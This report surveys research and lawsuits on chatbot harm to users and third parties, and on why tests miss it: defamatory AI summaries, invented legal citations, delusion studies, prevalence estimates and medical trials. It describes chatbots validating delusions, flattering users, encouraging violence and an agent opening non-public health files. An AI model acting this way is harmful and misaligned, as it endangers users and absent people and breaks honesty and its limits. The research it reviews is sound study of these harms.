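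In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, readers allegedly did believe the false output. Wolf River, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued in 2025 over AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The company says these summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, its case will differ from Walters's on two points that counted against him: the readers were customers with no particular reason to check the claim, and the company lost money.

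Tests of factual accuracy are unlikely to catch either error. A test set is far more likely to cover presidents and film stars than a regional solar installer or a radio host with a specialist audience. Yet a model has usually seen much less text about lesser-known people and firms, so it has less information to draw on when asked about them.

### Invented precedents

The best-documented examples of users passing on a false output as their own work involve lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT to research a brief, which cited court decisions that did not exist. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and the answer was yes.

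Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed court decisions invented by ChatGPT. His order lists the ways such filings harm people who had no part in prompting the model. The other side spends time and money exposing the fake decisions, and the court loses time it needed for other work. The client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported, and judges may find their names attached to opinions they never wrote.

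The research error was unintended harm, since a lawyer gains nothing by citing cases that his opponent can't find. The judge's main complaint was that the lawyers stood by the cases after he had questioned them. They had a professional duty to check, so they carry more of the blame than a patient who trusts an answer about her own medicine. Checking is in principle the user's job, as a developer might argue, but lawyers have gone on making the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, had recorded more than 500 by November 2025.

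The five hundred entries in the database are few compared with all the documents that people file in the world's courts, and they include only the cases that somebody caught. Invented sources are unusually likely to be caught in court, because each side has a strong motive to look up every citation the other makes. A consultant's report or a school's safety plan may never have a reader with that motive, so the database is little help in estimating how often false outputs go unnoticed in other kinds of work.

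### Assistants that draw other people in

In each case so far, a person used or passed on the output, but an agent can act by itself. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Medicare and its patients were third parties to whatever task the agent was carrying out.

Researchers have mostly studied less dramatic cases. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied without estimating the size of an effect. It covers what happens when somebody else becomes involved with an assistant that keeps one person's memory, preferences and permissions. The team searched five research databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 4,086 records. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they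 kept 48 studies, then added 10 more by searching citations and Google Scholar. To qualify, a study had to trace a risk to the involvement of another person. The 58 studies described 118 such risks, which arose in five ways.

| Pathway | How another person becomes involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared use | Several people use one assistant | Relatives on a joint account can read each other's conversations |
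| Contact on the user's behalf | The assistant communicates with other people or their assistants | An agent questions its user's colleagues to gather information |
| Shared infrastructure | Separate users depend on the same storage or model | Two people's sessions use a store of temporary data that does not tell them apart |
| Information about others | The user's files and messages describe people who never use the assistant | An agent infers something sensitive about a friend from emails and calendars |
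| Sensing | A microphone or camera picks up people nearby | A bystander's remark alters the user's request |

Chen and colleagues also sort the risks into five domains. An assistant may lose track of who is speaking or whose history it is using. It may give one person's information to another. It may coordinate a group badly, for example by leaving one traveller's wishes out of a joint itinerary. It may follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them, or use resources without permission. Finally, it may disrupt people's relationships and surroundings. In one study of shared accounts, private prompts about a disagreement were later used as ammunition in a confrontation between the people involved.

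If the assistant remembers the carer's own prescriptions from earlier chats, it might check her mother's proposed dose against the wrong person's medicines. The review found this sort of mix-up in assistants for households, care settings and cars. Several research teams have tried keeping a separate memory for each recognised speaker, but that helps only when the other person speaks. Here the mother never speaks to the assistant, so the model has to work out from her daughter's typed question which of them it is about.

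For 94 of the review's 118 risks, the original study had its own evidence, such as an experiment or interviews, while the other 24 rested on argument. More than half of the studies were preprints. Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the risks. The counts cannot show how common any harm is, because the review would have excluded a study that found no risk.

The review also contains little about people like Adams and Walters. Chen and colleagues did not search systematically for legal cases, and about four-fifths of the roles they coded belonged to people who used the assistant or communicated through it. Adams would presumably fall under the pathway for information about others, since her son typed things about her into ChatGPT, but Chen and colleagues treat that pathway mainly as a threat to privacy. The bank's complaint, however, is about what ChatGPT concluded from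 the information.

### Why tests miss the third party

A transcript contains only the user's words and the model's, so a grader learns about anyone else through one of those two. A grader with Soelberg's messages would have had his account of the printer and of his mother's temper, but no account from her. The same is true of the prompts in an offline evaluation, whose writers usually imagine a person asking for something and then decide what would help that person. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) point out that much of the research on chatbots and emotional coping also studies the user and the chatbot as a pair, although people cope with distress largely through their relationships with others.

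An A/B test has the same gap in its feedback. ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that his vigilance was "fully justified". Like the daughter who wants permission to cut the dose, a frightened man who reads that somebody finally believes him may well press the thumbs-up button. If he had, the company would have recorded a satisfied user but no feedback from his mother, who could not rate the reply. If it also used such ratings in training, the next model might have agreed with him even more readily.

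Milder versions of this must be far more common than killings. For example, a user describes a quarrel with a sister, the model takes the user's side, and the user sends her a colder message than they otherwise would have. The user may still sincerely give the conversation the top rating. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) lists third parties separately among those whom AI can harm emotionally, and argues that frameworks built around the individual user leave this harm out. The paper is mainly conceptual and doesn't measure how common such harm is, but it cites experimental evidence that flattering advice makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

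Third parties may also never discover that a model was involved. Suppose that 1,000 people look up a firm, 10% of them see a false summary saying that the state is suing it, and 5% of those would otherwise have become customers. With these invented figures, the firm loses five customers. Because they never call, the firm has no reason to blame a search engine for a slow month. Wolf River could sue only because it believed it had traced cancelled contracts to the summaries.

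Even people who do know about the model have few ways to reach the company behind it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. That would be misuse, but her difficulty in getting a response is also relevant to unintended harm. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the man's account closed and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first heard of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. Either way, she needed a lawyer and a court order to find out what ChatGPT had told the man, who could have rated any of its answers with one tap.

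Testers could catch some of these harms by checking how answers affect people other than the user. A grader might score each answer twice, once for the user and once for the person it describes, and fail any answer that accuses someone on the user's word alone. To catch false statements, testers could ask about obscure firms and private people whose records they have checked. For agents, they could record which outside systems the model interacted with, as well as whether it finished the task.

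Rewarding a model for always defending the absent person would be a mistake, though, because some users who think a relative is watching them are right. A woman whose husband has put tracking software on her phone needs to hear that he may be tracking her and how to get help safely, and an answer that offers her innocent explanations could put her in danger. A fair test would need pairs of cases that begin with almost the same message, one from a user in real danger and one from a user whose fear has no basis. In both cases, the model should probably ask what the user has seen before commenting on the relative's motives.

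## Chat logs and surveys: how often harm and its warning signs appear

Lawsuits and case reports show that chatbots can contribute to harm, but not how often they do. Researchers need many conversations or many users to find out, and they have been collecting data on both since 2025. Some started with people who said a chatbot had hurt them. The developers OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) looked for warning signs in conversations with their own products. The percentages reported in these studies range from a few hundredths of one per cent to more than 70%, largely because they are percentages of different things.

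### 185 accounts of harm

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to an online form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say a chatbot has harmed them emotionally. The group collected the answers between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and entries with too little detail, the researchers had 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners and friends. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account for symptoms, consequences and what the chatbot had done.

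The raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%). In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine accounts mentioned a hospital admission and 31 mentioned a lost job. Four accounts from relatives and friends described a suicide. The pairs of raters agreed about delusions only 71% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. A short account written months later often doesn't show how firmly someone held a belief.

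Users and the people around them described rather different things.

| What the account described | Users themselves (95) | Relatives, partners and friends (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

Loss of insight means no longer recognising that one's beliefs may be symptoms of illness. Users reported it about a third as often as relatives and friends did, as one would expect if people in a delusion do not know it. Relatives often cannot see the chat, and only one of the 90 relatives and friends said the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with 20 of the 95 users. The two columns cover different people, though, and a family may be more likely to write in when somebody is very ill.

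The last row is simpler to explain, because the form for relatives did not ask about earlier diagnoses. The study's combined figure of 32.4% for previous mental illness is therefore probably too low. More than half of the users who responded themselves already had a diagnosis, so much of the harm may be existing illness getting worse.

Among the 86 accounts that gave a date, most of the problems began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations. Morrin and colleagues mention both changes but accept that the cluster may simply reflect growing use. The form also opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered that summer best.

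### Nineteen people's chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) could read what the chatbots had written because 19 users or their families provided the logs. Many of the participants came through the same support group, so some people may appear in both studies. The logs contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, and two people's logs supplied 48% of the messages. Ifländer and colleagues describe the messages as conversations, which makes the study sound much broader than it is.

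The team drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might write, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to every message. Moore and colleagues say in one passage that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic and in another that more than 80% were, citing the same chart both times. Either figure sounds worse than it is, because the category includes ordinary encouragement and paraphrasing what the user has just written (36.3% of chatbot messages), which a good listener also does. A more worrying code, for telling users that they or their ideas had grand or even cosmic significance, applied to 37.5% of chatbot messages.

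The automatic labels are also rough. The researchers checked them by hand-labelling ten random messages for each code, 280 in all. Gemini applied the code being checked to 49 of these messages, while a majority of the human labellers applied it to 25. The error varies a lot between codes, but many of the study's percentages are probably too high.

Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged in the most serious categories. They confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which users expressed thoughts of violence against others. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. When one user wanted to kill people at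 an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards.

Elsewhere the paper gives 17% for replies that encouraged violence, which may be a mistake, since 16.7% is the figure for replies that discouraged it. Even if a third is correct, that is about 27 of 82 messages, from at most 19 people, so it is a poor guide to how a chatbot would respond to other users. The contrast between suicide and violence is more useful to testers. Developers may have done more to train these models to handle conversations about suicide than threats to other people, and a safety evaluation that covered only suicide would have missed the worse problem.

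The longest conversation in the logs had 5,067 messages. Some conversations began with screenwriting, physics or career advice, and a tester who read only the opening messages would have found nothing wrong.

### A week of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team led from Anthropic, instead studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, by which they mean that a conversation leads a user to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

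A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or did next, so the ratings mostly measure potential. Severe potential for distorting reality, which includes confirming a delusion or inventing information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, a number that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would be 76,000 a day. Signs that a distortion had actually taken hold, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, appeared in 0.048%. (These are not all a subset of the 0.076%, because the researchers also looked for such signs in conversations with moderate potential.)

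The rates differ widely by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. Software development made up roughly 40% of use, but its rate was below 1%, so a tester who sampled this traffic at random would spend much of the time on the safest conversations.

In some of the severe cases, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy, sometimes one involving the user's family, much as ChatGPT did in its chats with Stein-Erik Soelberg. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, which can't be determined from the user's account alone.

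Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted on Claude's suggestions and showed signs of regret. This is good evidence that an A/B test can reward a harmful answer, although the data cover only people who chose to leave a rating.

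The rates are less certain. Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The scheme would also miss some harm. An answer like the one in the Swiss case, which reassured a man without mentioning stroke, might well get a low rating because it contained no false statement and made no decision for him. A rate for Claude may also not hold for other chatbots, which respond differently and attract different users.

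### People at risk and harmful answers

OpenAI's best-known estimate counts people instead of conversations. In October 2025 the company said that each week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations "that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", as quoted in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

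800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, an estimated 0.15% of users show signs of emotional dependence in a given week, and about 0.07%, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI called the figures rough and said the groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total either, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

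The 1.2 million are people whose messages suggest that they are in danger, regardless of how well ChatGPT replied. Many of them might have been suicidal even if they had never used a chatbot, and some may have received an answer that helped.

OpenAI measured ChatGPT's replies separately. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standard. For suicide and self-harm, the reduction was about 65%, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm*, and clinicians who reviewed difficult test cases found 52% fewer problematic answers than from GPT-4o.

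A 65% reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If 10% of replies fell short before the update, 3.5% would afterwards, which is 42,000 replies a week if each of the 1.2 million people got one. If the starting rate was 1%, it would drop to 0.35%, or 4,200 replies a week.

Warning signs are also much more common than visible harm among people who use chatbots for company. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, such as leaving important judgements to the AI, and separately for harm. They found at least one sign in 72 conversations (63.2%) and observable harm in 12 (10.5%). At least 60 of the 72 showed no observable harm, so a safety system that treated every sign as an emergency would mostly have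 interrupted people who seemed all right. The rate of warning signs also depends on whether one counts conversations or messages, since only 9.8% of the users' individual messages contained a sign.

### The denominator problem

None of these studies has both the number of people harmed and the number who could have been, so none of them gives a rate of harm.

Dividing the 185 accounts by the number of ChatGPT users would not show how common harm is, because nobody knows what share of harmed people find a support group's form and fill it in. The accounts would represent 1,850 people if one in ten did, and 18.5 million if one in 100,000 did.

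A sample recruited for harm does not show how dangerous a given behaviour is, either. Chatbots reportedly validated beliefs in about half of the accounts that described delusions. That is the chance of validation given harm, whereas a developer needs to know the chance of harm given validation. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(harm | validation) = P(validation | harm) × P(harm) / P(validation)

Suppose one user in 100,000 comes to harm, and chatbots validate the beliefs of half of the harmed users but only a quarter of users overall. With these invented figures, one in 50,000 users who receive validation comes to harm, twice the overall rate. But if chatbots validate the beliefs of half of all users, those who receive validation are at no greater risk than anyone else. Telling these cases apart requires measuring validation among users who were not harmed, and neither Morrin's team nor Moore's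 had such a group. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so delusions appear in all 19 because of how they chose the sample.

Searches of public posts also do not show how common harm is. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, used 73 search terms related to sycophancy to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. About 2.56% of the discussion concerned delusions. That is a share of discussion about sycophancy, and they acknowledge that their counts are not true prevalence.

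Anthropic and OpenAI can search all their traffic, so they know the total number of conversations against which to measure a count, but they see only text. A classifier run on Bowen Wan's last messages could not have detected that she died. Sharma and colleagues could detect actual harm only when the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. Developers can also replay real conversations through an unreleased model, but this too can't detect harm that doesn't appear in the text.

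Labelling errors also have a large effect when the thing being counted is rare. Gemini flagged 133 messages for violent thoughts in Moore's logs, and the two researchers who read them rejected 51. Nobody can read every flag among 800 million users. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a figure of 0.1%, two-thirds of OpenAI's estimate, even if no user were suicidal. It might also miss people who write about suicide in euphemisms, which would lower the figure.

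Among the conversations that Claude users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have got worse, or users may have begun to confide in it more. A share can also rise because the set of conversations being counted has changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models made fewer basic mistakes, users had less reason to complain about them, so personal conversations may have become a larger part of those rated.

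Researchers can use surveys to ask about outcomes, but people can report only the harm they recognise. Most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted a false belief went on believing it. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of how patients use chatbots, describes a national survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. About one in five had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody they had asked. Some of the advice was surely good, but the survey's investigators suspect that flattery may explain part of the approval. A teenager who followed bad advice, found it helpful and told nobody would be counted as a satisfied user.

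Third parties are even harder to survey because many don't know that a chatbot was involved. The relatives who filled in the Human Line Project's form knew, but the questions were about harm to the user.

### Heavy use and distress

Kahlon and colleagues also describe a 2026 survey of 20,847 American adults in which more frequent AI use was associated with a roughly 30% higher risk of moderate depression. Chatbots may have made some of these people worse, but people who already feel low may also turn to a chatbot because it is free and always available. Losing a job can both depress people and give them more time to chat. The survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot separate these explanations, and statistical adjustment helps only with differences the researchers measured.

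Depression can be considerably more common among a chatbot's daily users than among other people even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone's mood. If 200 of 1,000 people are depressed, and 20% of the depressed people and 10% of the others use the chatbot every day, the daily users will include 40 people who are depressed and 80 who are not. A third of the daily users are then depressed, compared with 18% of everyone else.

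The survey of young people weakly suggests that something like this happens. After adjustment, those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had 1.89 times the odds of the others of having discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months. The more likely explanation is that people who are struggling look for help in several places at once, though a chatbot may have sent a few of them to a doctor.

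The direction of cause and effect is just as unclear within a single conversation. In Moore's logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Affection from a chatbot may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a long conversation may be more likely to become affectionate.

A follow-up study could at least establish whether heavy chatbot use or a user's problems came first. Researchers would recruit users before anything had gone wrong, preferably at random from everyone who uses a product. They would measure users' mood, sleep and beliefs with standard questionnaires, then repeat the measurements over many months while collecting chat logs with consent. There would be more reason to suspect the chatbot if heavy use predicted worse mood later among people who had started out equally well, and less if low mood came before heavy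 use. Both patterns could occur in different people, and an event such as a divorce during the study could cause both heavy use and low mood in the same person. Comparing users who received a new model early with similar users who received it late would also help, provided that the company, not the users, chose the date.

Researchers would have to get the outcomes from outside the chat, for example from medical records or interviews with relatives. They would also need to trace people who dropped out, because those who became seriously ill may be the least likely to fill in the next questionnaire.

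Such a study would have to be very large to measure how often the worst outcomes occur. If a harm affects one user in 10,000 each year, following 10,000 people for a year would turn up about one case on average, with a more than one-in-three chance of finding none. Isolation and lost sleep are presumably much more common, so a smaller study could measure them.

Moore and colleagues want long-term studies of this kind, designed not to harm participants. Protecting participants would also affect the results, because a researcher who finds a suicidal message in someone's log has to get that person help, which changes the outcome the study was meant to record.

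## Experiments with human participants: why good test scores do not protect users

Even a long follow-up study cannot rule out that something other than the chatbot harmed its users. To address this, researchers can decide at random who uses a chatbot. With enough people, the groups will be similar in age, health and temperament, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. But researchers cannot ethically give possibly dangerous advice to people in an emergency, so most of these experiments use imaginary illnesses or minor problems.

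### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were ill. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, revising each until they agreed on the best response. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a severe headache. Participants chose a response on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition they considered relevant. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that would count as correct.

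The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, and each group produced 600 responses.

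The models alone, given the full text of a scenario, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, with odds 1.76 times as high. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 34.5% gives odds of about 0.53. Multiplying by 1.76 gives 0.93, or a success rate of 48%, which means that more than half of the control group's answers also named no relevant condition.

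The gap of 60 points between the models and their users in identifying conditions is less alarming than it looks, because a patient who goes to hospital in time does not need to know the name of the illness to be safe. The scoring also favoured long lists, since one correct condition was enough and wrong ones were not penalised. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have listed more. The gap was much smaller on the more important question of what care to seek. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. A chatbot was about as useful as a web search for this decision, and people in all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was.

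### Where the right answers went

The researchers could trace how often a relevant condition made it from the model to the participant's final answer.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition at the end | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most |

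A developer who chose among these models by their scores when tested alone would have picked Llama 3, but its users did no better than GPT-4o's. Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone and highest in conversations with users, although the margins of error for the conversation scores overlap.

The models sometimes failed to give a correct answer because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Someone with a stomach ache may not know that its exact position matters. Patients also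 leave out information when they talk to doctors, which is why doctors ask questions.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the preformulation gap. Medical tests usually start with a case that somebody has already described clearly, whereas patients start with a worry that may be vague, played down or wrongly framed. The man in the Swiss case, for example, left out his suspicion of a stroke. The paper suggests testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. Both behaviours would help the carer who wants to cut her mother's dose.

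The models also made mistakes. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it wrote at length about a term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave the participant part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

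Participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when the model had mentioned it. Of the conditions they named, 38.7% were correct, compared with about 34% if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions, so they were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

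The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, twice as often as participants named one at the end. So in at least half of the conversations where the participant named no relevant condition, the model had mentioned one. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the danger to the models' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information", but that is only part of the explanation.

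The best example of inconsistency is the advice GPT-4o gave two participants with the headache scenario, which describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, a typical sign of this kind of bleed. But if the missing detail explains the bad advice, GPT-4o should have asked about it, and the other symptoms needed urgent attention anyway. The difference may also be partly due to chance, which the researchers could have checked by sending each message many times.

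### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted these results. For the first, they took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. They compared scores for each of the three models on each of the ten scenarios. The model's exam score was higher than its users' success rate at naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their success rate at choosing care in 26.

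The models' exam scores barely rose and fell with their users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. A developer therefore could not correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount, as would be possible if they were always 40 points too high.

There is strong evidence that a good exam score does not guarantee good results for users, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated, because some scores are based on very few questions. MedQA had ten questions on subarachnoid haemorrhage and six on tinnitus. With six questions, one lucky guess raises the score by 17 percentage points, and that much noise could hide a moderate relationship.

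For the other test, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users, which are language models that play a person talking to the model under test. They gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, far more often than people did.

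The simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose wrongly. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing care on one scenario than on another, people scored only about three points higher. The relationship was similar or weaker for the other two models, and there was none for naming conditions.

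A likely reason is that GPT-4o wrote complete, orderly messages and used everything in the replies, but the researchers did not test this. They also tried only one set of instructions on one model from 2024, and other teams have since built simulated users in different ways. The result therefore does not show that all simulated users will fail, but it is a good reason to compare any simulated user with real people before trusting it.

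Testing with real people may be less expensive than developers assume. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, although the doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more. Collecting the data took just under eight weeks. For a company that releases a new model every few months, that delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the money.

### Old models and pretend patients

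The models in the trial are now out of date. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published their paper in February 2026. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, which suggests that medical knowledge was not the main problem. More of it could raise that figure by at most about five percentage points. To help users much more, a newer model would have to ask better questions and make it clearer which of its suggestions matters most. Newer models may well do both, but an exam score would not show whether they do.

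Language models make some medical mistakes even when no patient is involved. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares GPT-5.5 and two other models on questions that patients might ask about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of clinically acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes underestimated urgency and made major safety errors, especially in acute cases.

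The effect of using imaginary illnesses is harder to assess. A participant who feels no pain and will be paid £2.25 regardless may type a careless message, whereas a real patient can feel where it hurts and has a strong reason to say so. But real patients may also be frightened, embarrassed or hoping for reassurance, so the rates in the trial could be lower or higher than those in real life.

The comparison with the control group is more reliable because both groups were pretending. But pretending may have put chatbot users at a disadvantage, because they had to describe symptoms they did not have, while people using a search engine could compare a web page about headaches with the text of their scenario.

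### A chatbot before a hospital appointment

An experiment with real patients avoids this problem. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one run with a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. When patients booked an appointment online, the researchers randomly chose who got a link to a medical chatbot, built on a general-purpose language model that the paper does not name. They then used hospital records to see what happened at 11,666 visits, half of them by patients with the link.

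Patients with the link were less likely to leave with a prescription, by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%. They were more likely to have a diagnostic test, by 2.7 points from a baseline of 23%. Patients had used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had a link. If having the link made no difference to those who ignored it, the whole effect came from the others:

4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

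This is a very large effect for one short conversation, though it applies only to patients like those who chose to use the chatbot, who were more often young, male and employed than the other patients. The change appeared mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, so the chatbot probably worked by changing what patients asked for.

The conversation logs contain a possible explanation. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary scan. That is one possible motive, but a developer that cared only about patients' safety would also want warnings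 about antibiotics.

A grader who checked these answers one at a time would probably have passed most of them, because a warning about side effects is accurate and looks responsible. The effect of these warnings on a patient's care depends on the hospital. Overprescribing is common in China, so some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary. The same warnings could do harm where doctors prescribe sparingly and patients already tend to stop taking their tablets.

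There was no sign of short-term harm. Patients with the link were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant, and some of those who did not return may have gone elsewhere. The researchers do not claim to know whether patients were better or worse off overall. In surveys, doctors said patients who had used AI described their symptoms more clearly. Unclear descriptions had led to many of the wrong answers in the Oxford experiment. Patients with access to the chatbot said they were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Only 13% of the patients invited to the survey responded, so the hospital records are much better evidence.

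Two other trials that Chen, Li and colleagues cite found clearer benefits when the hospital itself used the AI. In a 2024 trial by Wan and colleagues, a chatbot that assisted nurses at outpatient reception made patients more satisfied. In a 2026 trial by Tao and colleagues, a chatbot that took patients' histories before they saw a specialist shortened consultations and improved coordination. In both trials, professionals were there to act on what the patient had told the chatbot, whereas participants in the Oxford study had to interpret a chatbot's answers alone.

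### Flattering advice about quarrels

People who ask about a quarrel may want to hear that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

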